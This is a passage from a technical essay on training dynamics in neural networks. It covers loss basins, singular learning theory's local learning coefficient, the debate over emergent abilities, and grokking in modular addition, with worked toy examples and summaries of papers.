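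Sibling runs can share a basin in the linear sense but not in this one. Di Carlo and his co-authors found a curvature bump between ResNet-20 siblings even when the copies were made late enough in training that no loss barrier remained. Noise therefore tends to keep two linearly connected siblings in separate parts of the region, and by this standard the network commits later than the commitment time defined by linear connectivity.

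In the toy network the walls are instead steeper at the ends than in the middle. The curvature across the curve ab = 1 is 2(a² + b²), which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) but 4 at (1, 1). Noise pushes the weights from both ends towards the middle, so all three points lie in one region in this sense.

### Phases in singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory treats learning as Bayesian, so every setting of the weights has a probability given the data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a phase as a region of weight space and examines how much probability each region receives.

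The answer depends on how much volume the region's good solutions occupy. Take a minimum w* and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near it whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Patterning* (2026) likewise defines it by restricting a volume integral to a neighbourhood of the minimum. At the bottom of an ordinary bowl with d dimensions, the LLC is d/2. In two dimensions, for example, a tolerance four times smaller halves the radius of the low-loss disc and leaves a quarter of its area, so λ = 1. When there are directions along which the loss does not rise, or rises more slowly than in a bowl, the LLC is lower and the solution is more degenerate. Sometimes the volume also contains a power of ln(1/ε). *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the loss a²b² as its example, where the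 volume around the origin shrinks roughly as ε^(1/2) ln(1/ε).

A slightly different loss shows why the LLC is local:

L(a, b) = a²b⁴

The loss a²b⁴ is the squared error of a network that multiplies an input of 1 by a once and by b twice, when the correct output is zero. The loss is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin and so form a connected set. Near (1, 0) the loss is about b⁴, which is below a tolerance ε when b is within ε^(1/4) of zero, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/4. Near (0, 1) the loss is about a², which is below ε when a is within ε^(1/2) of zero, so the LLC is 1/2. If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the low-loss strip becomes half as wide near (1, 0) and a quarter as wide near (0, 1).

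For a region with minimum loss L and coefficient LLC, the theory gives the free energy after n training examples as approximately

F ≈ n L + LLC · ln n

A region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so regions with lower F are more probable. Better fit lowers the first term of F, and greater degeneracy lowers the second. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.010 and an LLC of 100, while region B has a loss of 0.012 and an LLC of 60. With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,021 for A and 673 for B, so B, the more degenerate region, is more probable. With a million examples, F is about 11,382 for A and 12,829 for B, so A is more probable. The switch happens at about 248,000 examples, and it is abrupt because each probability depends exponentially on F. In the theory, this is a first-order phase transition.

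When two regions fit equally well, only the second term matters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the difference, (LLC_a − LLC_b) ln n, to compare solutions that memorize with solutions that generalize. On the loss a²b⁴ with 10,000 examples, the neighbourhood of (1, 0) has about ten times the probability of that of (0, 1), ignoring constant factors. A run that moved from (0, 1) through the origin to (1, 0) would change phase without its loss ever rising.

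Whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety*. The n in the formula counts examples, not training steps, and the theory assumes that the weights have had time to spread over all the regions according to their probabilities. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested the prediction that the free-energy difference between two phases determines how long a network takes to move between them, much as an energy difference sets the speed of a chemical reaction. The evidence was mixed on two small, well-known examples of phase transitions, one of them modular addition. Researchers can still estimate the LLC during training as a measure of the network's structure without assuming that free energy drives the changes.

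The table applies the five senses to three pairs of points. Each pair has zero loss at both ends.

| Do the two points share a basin? | (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) on (ab − 1)² | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on (ab − 1)² | (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a²b⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear basin | No, barrier 0.316 | No, barrier 1 | Depends on the threshold, barrier 0.022 |
| Connected low-loss region | Yes | No, at any threshold below 1 | Yes |
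| Basin up to symmetry | Yes, by rescaling | Yes, by changing both signs | No |
| Region that noise confines the weights to | Yes, noise pushes both towards (1, 1) | No, unless the noise is strong | Yes, noise pushes both towards the origin |
| Phase | LLC is 1/2 at both | LLC is 1/2 at both | LLC is 1/4 and 1/2 |

The "no" for symmetry in the last column follows from the LLC. Any smooth, reversible change of the weights that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC, so no such change can turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which has a different LLC. But the LLC does not capture every difference in shape. It is 1/2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1, although the curvature varies by more than a factor of two, because the steepness of the walls changes the volume only by a constant factor and does not affect the exponent.

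### Where a measured barrier misleads

Most experiments on late transitions will still rely on the linear barrier, since it takes far less computation to measure than the other quantities. Besides the problem of symmetry, it has several known faults, some of which make networks look more different than they are.

Averaging the weights of two networks can weaken the signals in the resulting network. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* cites a finding by Jordan and colleagues that even when the two networks' neurons are well aligned, the averaged network's activations may vary too little from input to input. Rescaling the activations corrects much of this, so part of the loss barrier between two solutions comes from the averaging and not from a difference between them.

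Ito and colleagues found that the error barrier between wide classifiers shrank as width increased, but a barrier in test loss remained. In their account, averaging the weights of two three-layer networks gives outputs a quarter as large as the average of the two networks' outputs. The averaged network picks the same class with less confidence, which raises the cross-entropy and leaves the error unchanged. After they rescaled the outputs by one constant, fitted on a fifth of the test images, the loss barrier also approached zero. Experimenters should therefore report the error barrier alongside the loss barrier.

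The barrier also doesn't show how performance changes along the line between two networks, because it measures only the worst point. When Kiss and colleagues moved about a tenth of the way from one aligned, very wide ResNet-20 towards another, test accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points before falling towards the midpoint. A pair of networks with such a gain near the ends can have the same barrier as a pair without one.

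For studying new mechanisms, the most serious problem with defining a basin by low loss barriers is that networks with little in common internally can have a low barrier between them. Ito and colleagues trained very wide networks from different initializations and averaged their weights without reordering the neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the rescaled loss barrier was 0.087, lower than the 0.173 they measured after weight matching. They attribute this to each network using only a small part of its many directions, so that the two sets of weights hardly interfere and the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of both. When they trained with less weight decay, the networks used more directions and were no longer connected by a low barrier. If this explanation is right, the averaged network contains two separate sets of features, and the low barrier does not show whether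 the original networks reach their answers in the same way.

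## When a change in training is qualitative, and when it is late

Researchers use "transition" about as loosely as "basin". It can mean a jump in a test score, a sudden drop in the loss, a new internal mechanism, a change in the local geometry of the loss around the weights, or a move from one basin to another. Only the last directly contradicts the trapping reading, and each of the other four can happen without a change of basin.

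### Changes that need no change of basin

A test score can jump even when nothing abrupt happens in the network. Suppose a model must give a ten-token answer and earns a point only if all ten tokens are right. During training, its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly through 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power.

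| Chance per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The exact-match score rises from almost zero to 60% while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would score zero about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to lack the ability. A run that moved down a single slope of the loss landscape could produce all four rows.

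The loss itself can also drop suddenly on a single slope. In the two-weight network with the loss (ab − 1)², if both weights start at 0.01 and follow gradient flow, the loss takes 1.6 units of time to fall from about 1 to 0.9, and then only 0.9 units to fall to 0.1. The weights stay equal, so they follow a straight line to (1, 1), and the loss falls all the way. Entezari and colleagues' formula still gives a barrier of 0.13 between the start and the end, because the loss along the first part of the line is higher than the linear interpolation between the endpoint losses. When the endpoints lie on either side of a sudden drop, it is therefore worth checking whether the loss rises anywhere between them.

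A network's mechanism can also change inside one linear basin. Suppose a network's output on the training examples is p + q and the correct output is 1, where the weight p is the strength of a memorized table of answers and the weight q is the strength of a rule that also works on new examples. The training loss, (p + q − 1)², is zero along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Training starts at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, and weight decay shrinks p by 1% per step and q by 0.1%. After 500 steps, q is about 0.85, and the test loss, (q − 1)², has fallen from 1 to 0.02. The network has replaced most of its table with the rule, and neither loss has a barrier on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones.

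The same is true of a change of geometry. With the loss a²b⁴, a run can move from the line a = 0 to the line b = 0, which halves its LLC from 1/2 to 1/4, while its loss stays at zero.

The reverse can happen too. In the one-weight landscape, a large step can carry a run across the ridge into the other valley. The loss and the curvature are the same at the bottom of both valleys, so measuring them there before and after the jump would show no change.

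### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about abrupt changes concerns model size, not training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better than chance. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Google's PaLM did better than chance only at 540 billion weights.

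Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played a part. On six of the tasks, they found that cross-entropy improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought scoring could be only part of the explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) generalized the scoring explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. If the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of weights N, for example as (N/c)^α with α negative, the chance of getting one token right is exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of an exact match on L tokens is roughly that value raised to the power L. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models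 did better than chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only when the correct option has the highest probability, so it can also jump.

Their argument explains many jumps, but not necessarily all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities. It also criticizes the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the total gain by a typical gain between neighbouring model sizes. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5 on this measure, below the threshold for emergence, despite the large jump at the end.

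Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation, that researchers usually trained only one model of each size. They trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but a researcher with one run per size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

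They found the same pattern in larger models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open language model, in 80 random ways, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-weight version scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight version learned the format consistently.

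None of this tests whether training commits to a solution early. Models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so no line in weight space joins them and there is no barrier to measure. But the same scoring problem arises when the horizontal axis shows training steps instead of model size.

### Jumps over training time

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) connected the two kinds of jump in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tested checkpoints of three language models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The three models' scores lay on roughly the same curve when plotted against pretraining loss. MMLU accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The probability of the correct option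 showed a similar threshold, so scoring answers as right or wrong does not fully explain it. This gradual climb after a sharp start is a weaker kind of transition than a jump.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest jumps over training time. It uses Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random weights. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that repeated an earlier one. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. The jump came at a different time in each run, and in some of the smaller models it never came.

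To find out what had changed, they took the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the checkpoint after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of just 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Some gain was to be expected, because these were the heads whose patterns helped most when replaced one at a time. Still, the result shows that the rest of the earlier network could already use the new patterns. The patch changes what the heads compute on one input, not the weights, so it does not show whether the weights crossed a barrier. Baherwani and colleagues also note that the tasks are elementary and all their models are small.

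*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together in a small language model. The way any one test is scored can't easily explain a shift in several measures at once.

Some changes occur in the same order in very different models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints with simple statistics of the training text. The models' predictions first resembled the overall frequencies of words, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. In 18 models trained for the paper, the word probabilities from different runs correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even between a transformer and two other architectures. Networks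 with different architectures do not share a weight space, so passing through the same phases is not evidence that two networks share a basin.

### Progress before the jump

Scores and mechanisms can also change at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that a capability may appear suddenly although its mechanism developed gradually. In the two-weight example, the loss drops suddenly, but the weights grow exponentially from the start because, while ab is small, a grows at a rate of about 2b and b at a rate of about 2a. By the time the loss has fallen to 0.9, the weights have grown from 0.01 to 0.23. Tracking the weights would therefore show steady progress during the loss plateau. Researchers have found internal measures that show similar progress in modular addition, the standard grokking task.

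The plateau gets much longer when more parts have to be learned together. With three weights, each again starting at 0.01, the loss (abc − 1)² takes about 49 units of time to fall to 0.9 and then only one more to fall to 0.1. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so all three grow slowly while they are small.

Baherwani and colleagues built a task with a similar difficulty. A small transformer receives 16 random bits and must output 16 others, each indicating whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd. Finding two of the three doesn't help, because without the third the sum is equally likely to be odd or even. The loss stayed on long plateaus and dropped sharply whenever the network found the inputs it needed for another output bit. In one drop they examined, two attention heads learned the right inputs together. When the researchers biased attention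 towards the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the hard part was finding the inputs, not computing with them.

A smooth loss can also hide many sharp changes. Suppose a hundred equally large groups of examples each go from a loss of 1 to 0 in a single step, one group every thousand steps. The average loss falls by 0.01 every thousand steps and looks like a straight line over the whole run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding such changes. For each example, the method divides the change in loss between checkpoints into contributions from movement along different high-curvature directions in weight space, then groups examples whose contributions follow similar curves over training. A breakthrough starts when a curve accelerates most, and it is hidden if this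 happens after the ordinary loss curve has become flat.

In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the positions of the digits, while the curves for single directions also showed when the model learned to carry. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) similarly suggests that a smooth loss curve can hide several transitions in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. If such changes are common, many more cases could support the argument from late transitions, but a model can make a breakthrough along one direction without crossing any barrier.

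### Training maps

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided whole training runs into stages rather than looking for one particular change. They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each task and computed 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. Such a model assumes that a process moves between a limited number of unobserved states, and that each state produces observations with its own average and variation. The fitted model gives a map of the states and the routes that runs take between them.

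For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, all 40 runs followed the same route. For modular addition, the routes split soon after the start. The runs that generalized fastest went directly from state 1 to state 3, while slower ones passed through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. All of them had memorized the training data in state 1, and the routes differed in how much the overall size of the weights, their L2 norm, fell afterwards. Runs tended to generalize early when this fall was moderate and later when it was smaller or larger.

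The forks depended on the training set-up. After Hu and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and reduced the batch size, the transformer learned modular addition by a single route and about 30 times faster. Removing two stabilizing features from the ResNet created a fork on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues could also calculate how long a run took to generalize from the share of time it spent in each state, which explained 98% of the variation for modular addition. But the calculation uses the whole run, so it can't forecast the delay.

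Two networks can be in the same state of such a map but in different basins. Reordering a network's neurons, for example, leaves statistics like the average size of its weights unchanged, but there can be a high barrier between the original network and the reordered one. All 40 CIFAR-100 runs follow one route in the map, even though they started from different initial weights and such networks are usually not linearly connected. A move from one state to another therefore shows that the statistics of the weights changed, but not whether the run entered a new basin.

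### Three clocks for "late"

Even a clear transition may be late by one standard and early by another. In a run of 100,000 steps that fits its training data by step 1,000, an abrupt change at step 10,000 comes well after the fit but only a tenth of the way through the run.

As a share of total steps, the change comes fairly early, 10% of the way through training. But that share depends on when the experimenter stops training, which has nothing to do with the network. If they had stopped at step 11,000, the same change would have come 91% of the way through.

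The change comes 9,000 steps after the network fitted its training data, so it is late in that sense, which is the one that matters in grokking. This sense is hard to apply to language models because, as Du and colleagues point out, they usually underfit their training text. Du and colleagues add that a model may already fit some patterns, such as the addition of numbers, while underfitting the text as a whole, so the steps may need to be counted from a different starting point for each pattern.

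The third clock starts at the network's commitment time, and only this clock bears on premise 2 of the argument from late transitions. If siblings copied at step 2,000 and trained to the end are linearly connected, the change at step 10,000 comes after commitment and premise 2 is true. If only siblings copied after step 12,000 are connected, the change comes before commitment, even if the network had fitted its data long before.

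Researchers seldom measure this, because it requires training siblings from many checkpoints, each time past the transition. The nearest evidence for language-model pretraining is indirect. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) interpolated between checkpoints from a single run of a one-billion-weight Pythia model. The earliest checkpoints were not linearly connected to later ones, but checkpoints became connected "quite early" and stayed so until the end. Averaging checkpoints also began to help at about step 8,000, roughly 6% of the way through training. This is some evidence that the run stayed within one region from then on, although the experiment covered only certain pairs of checkpoints. It doesn't show when the run committed, because siblings copied at step 8,000 could still have separated from each other.

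Other experiments start the siblings from different pretraining checkpoints but train them on a new task. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) does this, as do Kwok and colleagues, who found the highest barriers when starting from the final checkpoint for two of their five tasks. These barriers measure how sensitive the later training is to noise, not whether pretraining had already settled on a basin. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia models are dated only on the first clock. Dating them on the third clock would require training sibling runs from checkpoints before each jump.

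## Grokking as drift along one region or a jump between two

Grokking is the best-understood late transition because its standard task, modular addition, is small enough for researchers to work out what the network computes. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to P − 1, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P, just as 10 + 5 gives 3 on a twelve-hour clock. With P = 97 there are 9,409 possible pairs. The OpenAI researchers who first reported grokking trained a two-layer transformer on a random half of them. The network soon answered every training example correctly, but its accuracy on the other half rose only much later.

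In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums for P = 113. Every step used all the training sums, so there was no minibatch noise. The network fitted the training sums early, and its accuracy on the others came close to 100% after about 10,000 steps. They then examined the trained network's internal workings.

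### The Fourier mechanism

The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it turns the number a into the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Later layers combine the angles of a and b with the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder.

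A single frequency would pick out the correct answer by only a small margin, because the correct answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's computation. Keeping only the five frequencies in the outputs lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry those frequencies (a cosine and a sine for each) raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

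### Why weight decay favours it

A memorized table must store something for each of the 3,800 or so training sums, while the Fourier mechanism handles all of them with the same few directions. The Fourier mechanism can therefore fit the training data with smaller weights. This matters most once the network has fitted the data and the gradient is small. In this experiment, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that no longer helps to lower the training loss shrinks by 63% in 1,000 steps.

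Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the outputs and measures how well the Fourier mechanism works by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures how well the network does on the training sums without the mechanism. The network memorized the training sums up to step 1,400. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the training and test losses stayed flat. The sum of the squared weights also fell. The test loss dropped suddenly only after step 9,400, when the network was removing what remained of the memorized table.

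The new mechanism was thus in place well before the test loss changed. This matches the example in which the rule, q, gradually replaced the table, p. The paper also reports that networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay and did not grok at all without regularization.

### Drift along the set of good fits

One explanation of grokking is that the weights slide slowly along the set of settings that fit the training data until they reach a part that also generalizes. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a result of this kind for gradient flow with a small amount of weight decay λ:

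dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here F is the training loss. At first the gradient dominates, and the weights move almost as they would without weight decay until they reach a set of points where the gradient is zero. Only the weight decay term −λw remains there. Moving away from the set would raise the loss, so the gradient cancels the part of −λw that points away from it. The remaining part moves the weights along the set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. Since this term is proportional to λ, the movement takes a time of order 1/λ, which is very long when λ is small.

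*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) makes the same claim and illustrates it with a three-weight linear model that learns to add three numbers. In four runs from different starting points, the weights reached the plane of zero training loss and then moved straight across it to the smallest solution, near (1, 1, 1).

A small calculation shows why such a slide can look like a jump. Suppose the only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so that the training loss is zero whenever the weights add up to 3, and the run reaches this plane at (3, 0, 0). The model's output for 0 + 5 + 5 is then 0. As weight decay moves the weights towards (1, 1, 1), the output after time t is 10 × (1 − e^(−λt)), which is 6.3 at t = 1/λ and 9.5 at t = 3/λ. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the output is wrong until about t = 3/λ and right from then on. The training loss stays close to zero throughout, and copies of the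 run made at any point end at the same weights.

The theorem does not cover the standard experiment, however, because it assumes that training without weight decay would settle at a finite point. With cross-entropy, a network that answers every training example correctly can usually lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs, so the weights never settle. Boursier and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic regression tasks, where this problem does not arise.

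The weights can keep moving without weight decay. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, reproduced grokking for P = 97 with weight decay set to zero. Training accuracy reached 100% at around step 1,000, when the training loss was about 0.002, and the loss fell to about 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99%. They argue that the gradient from this remaining loss keeps moving the weights. Their network also used dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the signals during training. Dropout is a form of regularization, so the result is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that their networks needed some regularization.

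Tian and colleagues describe grokking using two regions of weights, one with low loss on the training sums and one with low loss on the validation sums. The run enters the first region quickly and reaches the overlap late. *Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, had earlier given a one-dimensional version of this picture. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, the training loss typically looks like an L and the test loss like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data on the flat part of the L and generalize only once its weights have shrunk to the size where the test loss is lowest.

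Tian and colleagues tested whether the good solutions are connected by training pairs of networks from different random starts on all 9,409 sums and joining them with the layer-by-layer method described earlier. In ten trials, the loss along the paths stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. They conjecture that all the weights with a loss below 0.0015 form a single connected region. Because both networks in each pair had learned the whole table, the paths show that generalizing solutions are connected to each other, but not whether a memorizing solution is connected to a generalizing one.

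### Competing basins

The rival explanation is that memorizing and generalizing solutions lie in separate basins, and training eventually moves from the first to the second. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* develops this explanation for networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. In this account, both basins have a training loss near zero, and the generalizing one is preferred because its local learning coefficient (LLC) is lower.

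The paper derives a formula for the LLC of each solution. For memorization, it assumes that the hidden neurons stay almost as they were at the start and only the output weights adapt. The LLC is then half the number of output weights that have an effect, so it lies between ½P(2P − 1) and ½PK. For the generalizing solution, the paper counts all the weights. Each neuron has 2P incoming and P outgoing weights, but changing them along one direction has no effect, because scaling up the incoming weights can be offset by scaling down the outgoing ones. This leaves 3P − 1 directions per neuron, so the LLC is ½K(3P − 1).

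These formulas do not support the ranking. For P = 53 and K = 1,024, the values in the paper's main experiment, the LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and about 80,900 for the generalizing solution. The generalizing solution could have the lower LLC only if at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons were distinct and active, or at most 35 if the memorizing solution's LLC is at the bottom of its range. The paper notes that its formula is a reference value and that trained networks may fall below it. But it also finds that networks of every width generalize and that their final LLC grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so the number of distinct neurons seems to grow as well. The comparison is also uneven, because one formula holds the hidden weights fixed and the other does not.

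The measurements are better evidence. Across 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate detected this change from the training data alone. The total curvature of the loss also peaked before the transition and then fell, but it rose again after the network had generalized, while the LLC continued to fall. This is what one would expect if the run moves from a more complex solution to a simpler one. The measurements do not show what makes the run move, or when, and the paper acknowledges that the LLC ranks the basins while the dynamics of training govern the timing.

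### How much of the disagreement is about words

In a grokking run, the training loss is low when the network memorizes, low when it generalizes, and usually low in between. If the threshold for "low" is above any spikes along the way, the run's path connects the two solutions within one low-loss region. If their LLCs differ, they are also two different phases. On the loss a²b⁴, the move from one axis to the other through the origin was an example of a phase change within one connected region. The basin-selection paper describes the weights as moving "within the low-loss landscape" from a complex region to a simpler one, which also fits the drift view.

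The drift and jump accounts make different predictions only if a jump requires the training loss to rise along the way. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases* makes this stronger claim by treating grokking as an escape over a barrier, in which case noise should matter a great deal. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without minibatch noise. That counts against noise as a general requirement, although an adaptive optimizer can itself cause loss spikes, so a run without minibatch noise may still cross a barrier.

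If grokking is drift towards a single smallest solution, sibling runs should end up together, but if it requires a jump over a barrier, one run could cross while its sibling stays behind.

### A data split that removes grokking

Tian and colleagues also changed which sums the network was trained on. When a random half of the table is used for training, the network has seen about half of the held-out sums in the opposite order, which has the same answer because a + b = b + a. They made a split that always keeps (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side, with 4,705 sums for training and 4,704 for validation. They kept the network, optimizer and settings the same. Validation accuracy stayed low in every repeat of the experiment, across ten random seeds and different splits.

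This rules out some simple explanations of grokking. The training set was the same size, so the number of examples alone cannot determine whether a network groks. The loss spikes known as slingshots still occurred, so they are not sufficient for grokking. Some Fourier frequencies also stood out slightly in networks that never generalized.

A better measure than the number of examples is coverage, the share of sums that the network has seen in at least one order.

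| Training data for P = 97 | Coverage | Did the network grok? |
|---|---|---|
| Random 50% of the sums | 0.747 | Yes |
| Random 45% | 0.695 | Yes |
| Half the sums, 60% of mirrored pairs kept together | 0.680 | Yes |
| Half the sums, 70% of mirrored pairs kept together | 0.648 | Not completely |
| Random 40% | 0.637 | Not completely |
| Half the sums, all mirrored pairs kept together | 0.500 | No |

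The threshold falls between about 0.65 and 0.68, whichever way Tian and colleagues reduced the coverage. So the symmetric split seems to work like a smaller training set.

They conclude that the landscape is the primary cause of grokking, and that learning rate, weight decay and initialization are secondary because they only affect how a run moves through it. The experiment shows that changing the data alone can remove grokking. But the same weights do well on the whole table however it is split, so the generalizing solutions still existed. The new split changed the training loss around them, and no run reached them under these settings.

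Networks trained differently might have grokked on the symmetric split. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the sums, which for P = 113 gives a coverage of 0.51, almost the same as the symmetric split, and their networks grokked. Their network and P were different, but they also used strong weight decay, while Tian and colleagues used none. I would therefore not treat the threshold of 0.65 as a property of the landscape alone. Running the symmetric split with strong weight decay would test this directly.

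As further evidence, Tian and colleagues varied the amount of data. On a harder task, computing the remainder of x to the power y, they trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As the range of x and y grew from 97 to 1,997 numbers, fewer combinations led to memorization, until none did, and more led straight to generalization. They infer that more data aligns the training and validation regions, and suggest treating grokking as a sign that there is too little training data for the size of the network. They acknowledge that this is an indirect measure. In a separate test, they pushed networks to fit one half of the data and fail on the other. The networks eventually failed on both halves, but this may only mean that the task had become too hard to learn.

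### Early warnings and interventions

If the weights are moving during the plateau, it should be possible to detect this before test accuracy changes. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a quantity called the commutator defect. Take one step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, and call the resulting weights θ_AB. Then start again from the same weights and take the steps in the opposite order to get θ_BA. The defect is

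D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weights and η is the step size. If the gradients did not change from place to place, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. A large D means that the loss is strongly curved in the directions in which the two steps move.

Xu tested this on two tasks besides modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task it tracks how deeply a sequence of parentheses is nested. The defect rose sharply before test accuracy did in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of the 15 Dyck runs. In the slowest SCAN run, the defect rose at step 3,000 and the network grokked at step 115,000.

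Xu fits a power law to the time between the warning and the transition, with an exponent slightly above 1 on all three tasks. The fit is close, but that is expected whatever the cause if the warning always comes early, because the time that remains is then nearly the whole time to grokking. The warning is a poor predictor of when a particular run will grok. In two Dyck runs at the same learning rate, it came at steps 1,000 and 13,500, but the first run grokked at step 44,000 and the second at step 29,000. In modular arithmetic, the curvature also grew 30 to 50 times in control runs that never grokked, and Xu's threshold for a warning is a tenfold rise in the defect to a value of at least 20.

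The interventions are more informative. Xu first trained ordinary runs and found the few directions in which their weights mostly moved. Xu then started new runs from the same initial weights and either disturbed them or partly restricted their movement in other directions.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grokked | Grokked at 9,500 to 17,500 steps | Grokked at about 2,900 steps |
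| One large push that raises the defect | No effect | Did not grok | About 1,500 steps |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | No effect | About 8,500 steps | About 40% faster |
| Remove the gradient outside the main directions | Did not grok | About 28,500 steps | About 4,500 steps |
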